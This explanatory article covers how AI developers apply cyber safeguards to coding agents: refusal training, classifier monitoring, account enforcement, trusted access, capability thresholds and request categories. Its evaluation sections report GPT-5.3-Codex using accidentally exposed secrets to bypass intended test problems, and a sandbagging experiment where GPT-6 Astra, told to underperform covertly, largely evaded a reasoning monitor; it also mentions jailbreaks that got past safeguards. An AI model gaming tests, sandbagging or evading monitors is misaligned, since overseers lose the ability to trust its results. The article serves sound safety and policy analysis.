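# Cybersecurity safeguards for AI coding agents: safety training, misuse monitoring and trusted access

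## What are cyber safeguards for coding agents, and why are they needed?

Cyber safeguards for coding agents are measures that AI developers take to keep models that write and run code from helping people break into computer systems. A coding agent, or agentic coding model, works on software over many steps with little supervision. It reads a project's files, edits them, runs commands, looks at the errors and tries again. Its ability to find and repair security flaws helps defenders but can also help attackers, so security specialists call it dual-use. Developers cannot remove this ability without ruining the product, so they combine several partial controls. They train the model to refuse certain requests, monitor its use, act against suspicious accounts and give vetted professionals wider access.

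Cyber safeguards for coding agents are a recent need because the agents themselves are new. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a move from models that complete a few lines in a code editor to models that work alone for hours or even days. Developers do confine these agents. For example, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs by default in a sandbox, a closed-off environment without network access where the agent may edit only the current project's files. A sandbox mainly protects the user from the agent's mistakes and from hostile text that the agent might read. Cyber safeguards are aimed at users who want to attack somebody else. A sandbox does little to stop these users, since they can switch on network access or transfer the agent's output by hand.

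### One request from two people

Suppose someone gives an agent the source code of a library (ready-made code that other programs use) for reading image files. They ask the agent to find a flaw in the library and prove that the flaw can be exploited.

The flaw is a vulnerability, which most definitions in the glossary entry *vulnerability* from NIST, the US standards agency, describe as a weakness that a threat source could exploit. For instance, the library might use the size stated in an image file without checking it, and copy more data than it has reserved room for. Brooklyn College's *Information Security* defines an exploit as a tool that misuses a vulnerability to attack a system. Here, the exploit would be an image file whose extra data makes the program run the sender's commands. While the library's maintainers don't know about the flaw, it is a zero-day and has no fix. Fortune (2026)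 reported that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 found over 500 zero-days during testing. A flaw is a zero-day only temporarily. Log4Shell, a flaw in a very widely used logging library, was one until late 2021, and Anthropic says that every scanner now detects it.

The request for an exploit may come from the library's maintainer, who wants proof that the flaw is real because many reports of security flaws turn out to be false alarms. It may equally come from an intruder who knows that a company's server runs the library. The wording can be identical in both cases, so it doesn't reveal who is asking, whether the owner of the affected system has agreed, or which machine the exploit will run against. The files don't help either, because anyone can download an open-source library, and an intruder can easily type "I maintain this code."

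Some people are also employed to act like intruders. EPFL, the Swiss technical university, defines a penetration test as an authorised simulated attack that evaluates a system's security. For example, a bank might hire a firm to try to break into its website through the image library. OpenAI uses a similar example to illustrate the general difficulty, noting that "find vulnerabilities in my code" can be the start of a repair or of an attack. Anthropic also distinguishes legitimate from harmful work of this kind by its context, meaning who does the work and under what authorisation.

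### Why skill at repair brings skill at attack

Fixing a security bug and exploiting it begin with the same work. The agent has to find which input makes the program misbehave, trace that input through the code and write a small test that reliably triggers the failure. Without the test, it cannot tell whether its fix worked. Such a test is close to what security researchers call a proof of concept.

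A proof of concept shows only that an attacker could reach a bug, whereas an exploit turns the bug into harm, for example by running the attacker's own code, according to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, a report from Anthropic (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). The report describes ExploitBench, which tests models on 41 already patched flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Each model received a vulnerable version of the engine together with the patch, and had to build an exploit. All the models could trigger the flaws, but on the benchmark's standard set-up only Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview ran arbitrary code, which it did for 21 of the 41.

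However, general progress in coding seems to close that gap. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a DeepLearning.AI article, Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview on security tasks, and its skill at them came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. Yet Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, a collection of patched flaws, with two hours allowed for each. The earlier Opus 4.6 did so in 15.

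Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic deliberately withheld cyber-focused training from Claude Opus 5, its July 2026 model. In one test, Opus 5 still found vulnerabilities 79.4% of the time, against 80% for the specialist-grade Mythos 5, but it produced working exploits in only 4 challenges, against 13 for Mythos 5. Leaving security out of the training may therefore hold back exploit skill for a while, but it did not hold back Opus 5's ability to find flaws. Anthropic attributes whatever cyber skill Opus 5 has to general gains in capability, so a model that is excellent at debugging will probably also be good at finding vulnerabilities.

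This gap lets developers allow one part of the library request and block the other. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its head of product management, Dianne Penn, gave a very similar example. In a Reuters interview published in Dawn's *Anthropic rolls out public version of Mythos without cybersecurity capability*, she said that Fable 5 would refuse a student who asked for vulnerabilities in a package, and that the weaker Opus 4.8 would answer instead. Anthropic loosened this rule for Opus 5. SecurityWeek reports that the model may search source code for vulnerabilities, but its safeguards still block it from generating exploits. The maintainer can therefore get help finding vulnerabilities, but not an exploit to prove them.

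### The four layers

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) argues that neither restricting knowledge nor vetting users would be enough alone, because cybersecurity touches almost every field. It also concedes that no system can prevent all misuse without severely hurting defensive work. Safeguards are therefore layered, and each layer is meant to supply a fact that is missing from the text of the library request.

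Safety training shapes which requests the model itself helps with. The model sees only the conversation and the files, so it has to judge a request by what the act would do, whoever asks. Sometimes that is enough, as when a user demands that it wipe a named hospital's patient records. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse or de-escalate requests for practical guidance on creating malware or stealing credentials, according to the company's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). The wording of the library request doesn't show whether it is harmful, so the model can give a safe completion, an answer that helps as far as policy allows and leaves out the dangerous part. It would explain the flaw and propose a patch but withhold the working exploit. Users may also try to get past the training with a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that defeats its safeguards. Asking for password-stealing code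 as a scene in a novel would be a crude attempt. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests.

Monitoring during use relies on classifiers, which are separate automated systems that sort requests, answers or the model's internal activity into risk categories. OpenAI's monitor for GPT-5.3-Codex also covers the agent's tool calls, which may reveal the target. In the maintainer's session, the agent tries its exploit on a copy of the library in the project folder and then writes the patch. In the intruder's session, it may target an unrelated server on the internet. The monitor can then block the answer or send the request to a less capable model, a measure known as fallback. But a careful intruder will copy the exploit out and use it elsewhere, which makes the two sessions look alike.

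Monitors can miss harmful cases or flag harmless ones, which are called false positives. Recall is the share of harmful cases that a monitor flags, and precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests come from intruders, and a monitor flags 40 requests, including 8 of those 10. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 20%, because it missed 2 harmful requests and flagged 32 harmless ones. Flagging more requests usually raises recall and lowers precision, and OpenAI chose to favor recall for GPT-5.3-Codex. The company's more thorough classifier had 88.8% recall and 24.1% precision on a deliberately difficult set of model responses, but the figures may differ on ordinary traffic.

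Account-level enforcement uses an account's history, which gives some evidence of intent. OpenAI concluded from its study of the threat that serious cyber risk is easier to see in whole operations or campaigns than in single actions, so it tracks each account's risk over time. Depending on the case, it may warn the user, restrict access to the strongest cyber capabilities, or suspend or ban the account. The maintainer's account would show months of work on one library, with patches, while the intruder's might show the same request for a dozen unrelated products and no patches. But a professional penetration tester's account can look much like the intruder's. OpenAI calls this layer "a relatively coarse-grained tool", and gives that as its reason for opening a trusted access programme on the day it launched the model.

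Trusted access gives users fewer restrictions once they verify their identity, which also provides some assurance about their purpose. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* page lets individuals verify themselves online and companies apply for whole teams, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) offers security professionals three tiers of access. For the maintainer, this is the most direct way to supply the missing half of her answer. But verification doesn't establish what she, or anyone else, may attack. A vetted tester whose contract covers one bank could still point the agent at another, and the target owner's permission is the one fact that no layer of safeguards establishes directly. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a page of rules for customers who build on its models, states that approval does not configure the scope of an engagement, and tells customers to check each sensitive action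 of an agent against the scope they have approved.

### From forecast to common practice

The layers of safeguards were put in place within a few months. According to the UK's AI Security Institute, the best models around April 2024 could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks. In August 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 27% of the company's capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to retrieve hidden text. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 76% that November.

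OpenAI rates its models under its Preparedness Framework, where a "High" rating brings extra safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max System Card* (2025), a report on the model's tests and protections, rated the model below High in cybersecurity but said OpenAI expected models to reach High "in the near future". On 10 December 2025, OpenAI announced that it was planning as though each new model could reach High. Eight days later, its *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* (2025) also rated GPT-5.2-Codex below High and repeated the forecast word for word.

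Seven weeks later, on 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex with all four layers in place. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level, but the model had passed all three of OpenAI's cyber tests, and the company could no longer rule it out.

OpenAI soon extended this approach beyond its coding products. *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), dated 5 March, presents the first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber capability, so users could now encounter them in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI also stopped rerouting cyber requests to a weaker model. It began blocking individual messages on some services, while on others it continued to rely on monitoring and later action against malicious users.

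Anthropic was more restrictive at first. In April it gave Mythos Preview only to a handpicked group of technology and security companies and declined to release it publicly until safeguards for its most dangerous capabilities existed, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). The public version, Fable 5, followed in June. On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra broadly, although it rated the model "Critical", the level above High. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that a model with this rating can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop new ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

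As of December 2026, the strongest public models are Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that those two models top the capabilities index of the research group Epoch AI. Gemini 4's standing is more disputed. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) calls one version, Gemini 4 Neon, an impressive improvement but still overrated.

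## How does a developer decide that a model needs them?

A developer tests the model before release and compares the results with a level of capability that it considers dangerous. The developer defines that level, chooses the tests and makes the final decision. Outside firms also test some models, but their findings are only part of the evidence. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that developers must also weigh how a model could help defenders.

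### What High and Critical mean

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model has High cyber capability if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It could do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" (decently protected) targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) sets two conditions for the Critical level as well, and a model can qualify by meeting either of them. The first is that it can find zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal. For example, a model that automates break-ins to company networks through known flaws might be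 High, while a Critical model could break into an up-to-date operating system through flaws it discovered itself.

A model rated High needs the safeguards on use that the previous section described. A model rated Critical also needs safeguards during development, because a model this capable could do damage without any malicious user. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) therefore requires safeguards that stop attackers from using the model's most dangerous abilities, and that quickly detect and contain harmful actions the model takes without authorisation. For Astra, OpenAI encrypted the saved copies of the model, monitored all its internal work with tools and paused any work that did not meet the new rules. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence for such decisions, and the company's leadership has the final say.

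### How Google and Anthropic draw the line

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets Critical Capability Levels, its equivalent of these ratings, for three kinds of misuse: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and harmful manipulation. Google's analysis of cyber risk starts from what an attack costs, whereas OpenAI's definitions describe what a model can do. For its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind studied several high-impact attacks, worked with experts to estimate the cost of each step, and considered how far AI could reduce those costs. This approach measures uplift more directly, since a model saves attackers little by giving them an ability they can already buy cheaply. But it depends on estimates of criminals' and governments' spending, which are hard to check.

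Google also has an alert threshold below the critical level. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached only the alert threshold for cyber, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a page that tracks changes to company documents. In April 2026 Google added another early stage, the Tracked Capability Level. Reaching it triggers assessment and mitigation in proportion to the risk, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the update. The new stage seems to matter less for cyber so far. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the tracked level separately for chemical and biological risks, but its cyber chapter assesses only the critical level.

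Anthropic's counterpart to these frameworks is its Responsible Scaling Policy, but the company reports cyber capability separately. Its latest system card has one chapter for evaluations under the policy and another for cyber, a structure that Mowshowitz (2026) follows in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cyber safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Anthropic therefore mainly has to decide who may use the model with fewer safeguards.

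### GPT-5.3-Codex and the precautionary rule

OpenAI's first High decision, in February 2026, shows how much a threshold can leave to a developer's judgement. OpenAI first looked at past incidents that had caused severe harm. Each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid detection. The company then assigned one test to each skill.

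For discovery, it used professional-level capture-the-flag challenges and gave the model many attempts at each. GPT-5.3-Codex only equalled its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex.

OpenAI measured consistency with CVE-Bench, in which a model must find and exploit real flaws in web applications without seeing their source code. OpenAI's experts consider these flaws fairly straightforward, so the test mainly measures how reliably a model succeeds. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and GPT-5.2-Codex 87%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the difference was only about three attempts out of 102, yet OpenAI's stated reason for keeping GPT-5.2-Codex below High was a lack of consistency.

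The clearest progress came on Cyber Range, which tests whole operations in simulated networks. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of the 15 scenarios (80%), and GPT-5.2-Codex passed 8 (53%). A model needed only one success in 16 attempts to pass a scenario, so these scores show the best it can do and are weak evidence of its reliability. The scores also don't rise with every new model, since GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which is older than GPT-5.2-Codex, had passed 9.

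The tests also had faults. In two Cyber Range scenarios, GPT-5.3-Codex found secrets that a logging service was exposing by mistake and used them to bypass the intended problem. After OpenAI fixed the fault, the model solved one scenario properly and failed the other. The first results had some value, because a real intruder would also use such a mistake, but they did not measure what OpenAI had intended.

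Even without such faults, each test covers only part of what a real attacker has to do. Capture-the-flag challenges follow a path their designers planned, and CVE-Bench covers only web applications. Cyber Range has no defenders to notice the intrusion and respond, and its networks contain less clutter than real ones. OpenAI therefore regards success on all three as necessary but not sufficient for a High rating.

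The tests are therefore better at ruling out High than at confirming it. Earlier models had failed at least one test, which helped OpenAI conclude that they were below the threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three, so OpenAI took the precaution of treating it as High.

Some outside results pointed the other way. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, found that GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, where a model must plan and carry out multi-stage attacks under realistic constraints. On Irregular's separate tests of vulnerability research and exploitation, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 75% for GPT-5.2-Codex. GPT-5.2 Thinking, a general-purpose model that OpenAI did not treat as High, scored 80%, although Irregular ran it with different supporting software.

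GPT-5.3-Codex's score of zero on CyScenarioBench is good evidence that it could not run a realistic operation by itself. The score doesn't rule out a High rating, because automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities would also be enough. But Irregular found no improvement in that skill either, so the case that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the High threshold and GPT-5.2-Codex had not rests mostly on the Cyber Range results. Treating the model as High was still a sensible precaution, since capabilities were rising quickly. Seven months later, Irregular reported that GPT-6 Astra had solved nine of CyScenarioBench's ten challenges at least once.

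### Why Anthropic held back Mythos Preview

Anthropic faced a clearer case in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. *Section 3*, a summary of the cyber chapter in the model's system card, reports that the model reached the top of nearly all existing cyber benchmarks. With little human steering, it could also find zero-days in open- and closed-source software and prove they were real with working exploits. Anthropic gave these abilities as its reason for limiting access to vetted partners, through a programme called Project Glasswing. In June, Anthropic wrote that models of this class had "reached a threshold where they present significant risks".

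It is less clear how big an advance Mythos was. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was unsure how much the model had improved flaw-finding in practice. The jump fits Mythos' large lead over Opus 4.6 on ExploitGym, which tests exploitation.

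The Frontier Model Forum has published remarks arguing that the cyber capabilities of today's leading models follow a long-standing trend rather than an unexpected jump. If capabilities are already rising steeply, a model can arrive seven months early and still fit that trend. But defenders would still lose seven months they need to find and patch flaws before attackers have similar tools, so Anthropic's decision doesn't depend on whether Mythos Preview broke the trend. The jump also doesn't seem to be a quirk of one set of tests, because Anthropic found that the next model, Mythos 5, was far ahead of Opus 4.8 at skills such as exploit development but only modestly ahead of Mythos Preview.

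### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical rating

At first, OpenAI applied its precautionary rule to Astra as well. On 7 August 2026, while the model was still in development, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

By then OpenAI needed new tests because it had retired its capture-the-flag challenges and CVE-Bench, two of the three tests behind the February decision. Recent models scored too close to the maximum on them for the results to be informative. Others had complained about this earlier. Axios quotes Slater, an executive at a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, as saying that public cyber benchmarks were "totally saturated" by the end of 2025. He has a commercial interest in better tests, but OpenAI's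 decision to retire two of its tests supports his claim.

One replacement was ExploitBench, the set of patched flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. A model gets partial credit for intermediate steps and full credit for a flaw if it manages to run code of its choice in any of five attempts. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried.

OpenAI suspects that contamination inflated this score. A test is contaminated when its answers, or material close to them, were in the model's training data. In one task, Astra failed to build an exploit for the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw in the same engine and used that one to run its code. This took real skill, but a perfect score that includes such cases doesn't show that Astra can exploit any flaw it is given.

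OpenAI therefore built a newer version of the test from 20 serious flaws in the same engine, all disclosed after Astra's training data ends. OpenAI reports that Astra ran its own code far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model, and generated much less text. Astra also found two zero-days during the test and used them in an exploit. It could not have learned these from public reports, so they are stronger evidence for the Critical rating than the perfect score. The published results come from Astra with the wider permissions that OpenAI gives to vetted defenders. Ordinary users have a more restricted version.

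Astra was also well ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol in other tests. OpenAI ran the first two tests in this table, and Irregular ran the other two.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Work out how privately written programs function, without their source code (best of four attempts) | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench | Exploit flaws in software like that in OpenAI's internal systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
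| FrontierCyber | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench | Carry out long attacks with many stages (solved at least once) | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Contamination is less of a worry in the first two rows because the SRE-Bench programs are private and all but one of the flaws in Sandbox Bench are zero-days.

OpenAI's experts then tested the model on widely used, hardened software. They gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and common research tools, and let it use up to 64 helper agents. They supervised it for safety and checked its results, but they were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research. These rules were stricter than in most AI-assisted security work, where a human researcher points the agent at promising areas and stops it from pursuing dead ends.

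The first target was a browser, and after 29 hours Astra had a working exploit that escaped its sandbox. The experts then realised that this copy lacked some of the public version's protections. They asked Astra to adapt its exploit to the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. The second target was the kernel, or core, of an operating system. Within 12 hours Astra had an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a chain of several vulnerabilities, while its system card describes an exploit that used one of the several flaws Astra had found. In both accounts, Astra went from an unknown flaw to a working exploit without expert guidance.

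### The disagreement over hardened targets

Irregular's results are harder to reconcile with the Critical rating. In its FrontierCyber tests, Astra found and exploited zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. One of these zero-days would let someone without a login read and change any data in a widely used database system. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven "Elite" challenges. This gap is important because both of OpenAI's conditions for Critical involve hardened targets.

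Different test conditions may explain part of the discrepancy. Astra had web access in OpenAI's exercise and spent a total of 41 hours on the browser, while Irregular tested it without access to the public internet. The two companies may also mean different things by "hardened". The official release of a major browser has strong protections, but some organisations add more of their own. OpenAI is withholding the names and exact configurations of its targets because some systems may still be unpatched. This is responsible, but outsiders can't yet tell whether Irregular would have called those targets fully hardened.

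Astra's successes in OpenAI's tests should count for more than its failures in Irregular's when the question is whether it has the ability at all. A working exploit proves that the model can build it, but a failed attempt may only mean that the model had too little time or the wrong tools. OpenAI describes its evaluations as a lower bound on what a model can do.

But the first condition for Critical refers to "many" hardened systems, and in OpenAI's expert exercise Astra succeeded against two. The zero-days from other tests strengthen the case, though some were in products that were not fully protected. The evidence therefore shows that Astra can defeat some hardened targets without help, and OpenAI judged that it could defeat many. OpenAI's more cautious wording of 7 August, that it could not rule out Critical, would have been easier to defend. The choice of wording probably mattered little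 in practice, since OpenAI had begun to strengthen its safeguards before it settled on the rating.

### When a low score is misleading

Contamination makes a model look more capable than it is. A model might also look less capable than it is by doing badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI tested this by telling Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told the model to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

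Astra was following instructions in this experiment, and OpenAI does not report that the model held back in its cyber tests. Still, OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that secretly tried to underperform. This limitation does not weaken the case for Astra's rating, which is based on what the model succeeded in doing. It would matter more if OpenAI wanted to place a later model below a threshold, because that decision would be based on the model's failures.

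## Which security requests are allowed, restricted or forbidden?

A developer that adds cyber safeguards to a model has to specify which requests they should stop. OpenAI published categories for this purpose in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, and Anthropic published its own in July for Claude Fable 5. OpenAI uses its categories to train the model, build its monitors and choose which accounts its staff should review.

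### The two sets of categories

| Category | Examples | Intended response to ordinary users |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: low-risk dual use | Legitimate or educational security work that could also support an attack | Full help |
| OpenAI: high-risk dual use | Complex exploitation, large-scale scanning, vulnerability research by an agent | Safe completion |
| OpenAI: harmful actions | Working malware, theft of passwords or data, destruction, all on other people's systems | Refusal |
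| Anthropic: benign | Debugging, patching known flaws, log analysis, malware analysis | Full help, apart from false positives |
| Anthropic: low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools already find | Help with many requests, but a block on a large share |
| Anthropic: high-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws that other widely available models would miss | Block |
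| Anthropic: prohibited | Ransomware, denial-of-service attacks, malware development, evading detection tools | Block |

OpenAI's scheme covers only behaviour related to serious cyber operations, so it has no benign category for work such as ordinary debugging.

Two of OpenAI's statements about the middle category are hard to reconcile. OpenAI writes that GPT-5.3-Codex gives a safe completion when a request is high-risk, but also that logged-in users have these capabilities by default and must verify their identity if they use them often. A user could not tell from these statements which answer to expect.

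A request outside the categories may still be blocked. Anthropic excludes scams without malware, cheating in games and the theft of cryptocurrency wallets from its cyber categories, but it blocks some of these with separate classifiers. OpenAI designed its scheme around sustained campaigns, such as espionage or large-scale financial attacks, and treats phishing and opportunistic ransomware as conventional abuse.

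### How the companies draw the lines

Both companies consider whether an ability helps attackers more than defenders. For Anthropic, the prohibited uses all help attackers more. Ransomware gives a criminal a working weapon and teaches a defender little, whereas a patch helps almost only the people who run the software.

The amount of possible harm can outweigh that comparison. Anthropic prohibits some techniques that it acknowledges defenders regularly use, including evading detection tools and copying data out of a network, because they could do great harm and often appear in real attacks. The target matters too. Testing the security of a power station's control system is defensive work, but Anthropic classes it as high-risk, along with tests of telephone networks and payment systems.

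Authorisation separates a penetration test from a break-in. Most of the work in Anthropic's high-risk category would be legitimate with the right permission, and the company planned to block it on Fable 5 only until it had better ways to limit access to trustworthy users. OpenAI's abuse policy, as the company quotes it to customers, forbids dual-use work done "without proper authorization, or in excess of granted authorization".

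OpenAI's approach is fairer to professional testers in principle, but it depends on whether the user has permission to test the system, which is the fact a model is least able to check. Anthropic's list consists mostly of techniques, which a classifier can recognise from the text of a request or an answer. But this approach blocks a tester with a signed contract as readily as an attacker.

### Work that the companies place differently

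Malware analysis means examining malicious software to learn what it does, so that defenders can recognise and remove it. Anthropic classes this as benign in its July list, while OpenAI groups it with penetration testing among the uses its trusted access programme supports. Anthropic's choice seems better, because the malware's author already knows how it works. A criminal might study someone else's malware to reuse it, but Anthropic separately prohibits help with modifying, improving or debugging malware.

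In practice, the two companies' policies may differ less than their labels do. OpenAI's list shows what vetted users may do with fewer interruptions, but the model doesn't necessarily refuse this work to everyone else. Anthropic called malware analysis and incident response benign in July, but in October it placed both in the lowest tier of its own programme for vetted professionals. It hasn't announced a change of mind, and may expect its classifiers to interrupt such work often enough that professionals need an exemption.

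The companies disagreed more sharply about evading detection tools. A bank that buys software to detect intruders may want testers to check whether intruders could evade it. Anthropic prohibited help with this on Fable 5, in the same category as ransomware, whereas OpenAI's programme explicitly supports it for authorised tests. The policies differ partly because Anthropic was describing a model open to everyone, while OpenAI was describing a programme for people it had checked.

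Anthropic has since moved towards OpenAI's position. Its October programme lets approved organisations develop offensive tools and imitate the methods of real attackers, which often involves evasion. Anthropic's examples of what it bans for all users, including vetted ones, include extortion, denial-of-service attacks and election interference, but not evasion. Although the examples are not a complete list, Anthropic now seems willing to permit some of what it prohibited on Fable 5 when the work is authorised.

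OpenAI has reclassified threat hunting, which means searching a network for intruders who are already inside. When GPT-5.5 was the main model, OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* grouped threat hunting with exploit development and penetration testing, as work for a specialised model with stricter checks on users. OpenAI now lists it under defensive operations. The earlier classification was hard to justify, since threat hunting offers an attacker very little, and Anthropic listed it under benign use in July.

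### A line that moves with other models

Anthropic considers it low-risk to help a user find a vulnerability that other companies' models or other widely available tools can already find. If they can't easily find it, the help is high-risk and Fable 5's classifiers should block it. Anthropic reasons that defenders gain more than attackers when someone finds a vulnerability and reports it responsibly, so banning all such work would do more harm than good. It makes an exception for very complex vulnerabilities that usually only top experts can find.

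Anthropic blocks automatic exploit generation regardless of what other models can do, because attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a public report or a patch.

Suppose that in July 2026 the image library contains a flaw that appears only when several rare settings coincide, and that no widely available model can find it. A user asks Fable 5 to check the code for flaws of this kind. The request is high-risk, and the classifiers should block it. By July 2027, three other companies have released models that find the flaw easily, so the same request is now low-risk.

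Anthropic applies similar reasoning when it rates jailbreaks. Its example is Log4Shell, a vulnerability that every scanner now detects. Mitchell (2026) explains in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that a jailbreak that made a model reveal the flaw before its disclosure would have been a major gain for attackers, but the same jailbreak would count as no gain today.

A relative rule concentrates restrictions where they might make a difference. If an intruder can get the same answer from another model, a refusal mainly inconveniences the maintainer. But Anthropic has not always followed this logic. In June, researchers at Amazon got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), less capable models, including Anthropic's Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot,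 could identify the same vulnerabilities. By the relative standard, this was low-risk work. Anthropic still trained a new classifier to block the technique, and accepted that it would flag more harmless coding requests. The company deliberately keeps a safety margin, which blocks some requests that are probably benign.

The rule is also difficult to apply. A user who asks for a search doesn't know which flaws the code contains, and the classifier doesn't have that information either. The classifier can also examine the model's answer, but Anthropic would have to run other models on the same code to classify a newly found flaw exactly. In practice, the system has to estimate the classification from how complex the flaw looks. Users can't look it up either, because no public list shows which flaws every model can find.

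A more serious objection is that competitors would set the limit. If every developer adopted the rule, one careless release could loosen the restrictions on all other models, even though nobody had judged the ability safe to release. Availability is also a matter of degree. An attacker who could find a flaw with a weaker model still benefits from a model that finds it at a tenth of the cost or searches a thousand projects at once. Anthropic's wording, "not easily found", allows for this but sets no threshold.

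Restricting access also hurts defenders. Maintainers most need to know about the flaws that only the strongest model can find, because other models will probably find them within months. Without trusted access, maintainers can't use the strongest model to find those flaws first.

The relative standard is therefore a reasonable test of whether one more model adds to the danger, but not of whether the danger is acceptable. It needs to be combined with a fixed limit, such as Anthropic's block on generating exploits.

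### Four versions of the library request

Neither company has published a ruling on a case quite like the image library, but their definitions suggest how they would classify four versions of the request.

| Request | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Explain a published flaw in the library and patch it | Low-risk dual use at most | Benign |
| Search the library's code for unknown flaws | Low-risk for a simple code review, high-risk for extended research by an agent | Low-risk if other models could find the flaws, otherwise high-risk |
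| Build a working exploit to prove that a flaw is real | High-risk dual use | High-risk dual use |
| Use the exploit to enter a company's server and steal its customer records | Harmful action | Prohibited |

The companies differ most on the second request. OpenAI judges it by how the work is done, including its scale and how much of it an agent does alone, while Anthropic judges it by how hard the flaw is to find. A long automated search that finds only simple flaws could therefore be high-risk for OpenAI and low-risk for Anthropic, and a short review that finds a very obscure flaw could be the reverse.

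They agree about the third request, the one the maintainer actually made. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the public version of GPT-6 Astra reviews and patches code but refuses to create proof-of-concept exploits. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks with its standard safeguards and 92% with the wider permissions meant for vetted defenders. Since the model can do the work, nearly all of the difference comes from the policy.

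If the user in the fourth request leaves out the theft and asks only for help getting into the server, the request becomes one for unauthorised access. Anthropic lists this as high-risk, one step below prohibited, because penetration testers do the same thing under contract. OpenAI's definition again depends on permission. Breaking into another company's server without permission is a harmful action, but an agreed test of the same server could qualify for trusted access.

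### Disputed labels and revised policies

Experts who work from the same definitions sometimes disagree on a label. Before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI asked testers to find content that its monitor should have blocked but had missed. It confirmed 132 of their 279 reports, accepting a report only if two expert labellers agreed that the content broke its policy. Some of the other 147 were probably testers' mistakes, and OpenAI doesn't report how many the labellers disagreed on, so these figures don't give a rate of disagreement. But the company lists such grey areas among its remaining risks, and says that training the labellers reduces the ambiguity without removing it.

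OpenAI tests the monitor on expert-labelled examples and deliberately includes borderline cases between low-risk and high-risk dual use. For some of the monitor's apparent errors, another expert might have chosen the same label as the monitor, which affects how far its scores can be trusted.

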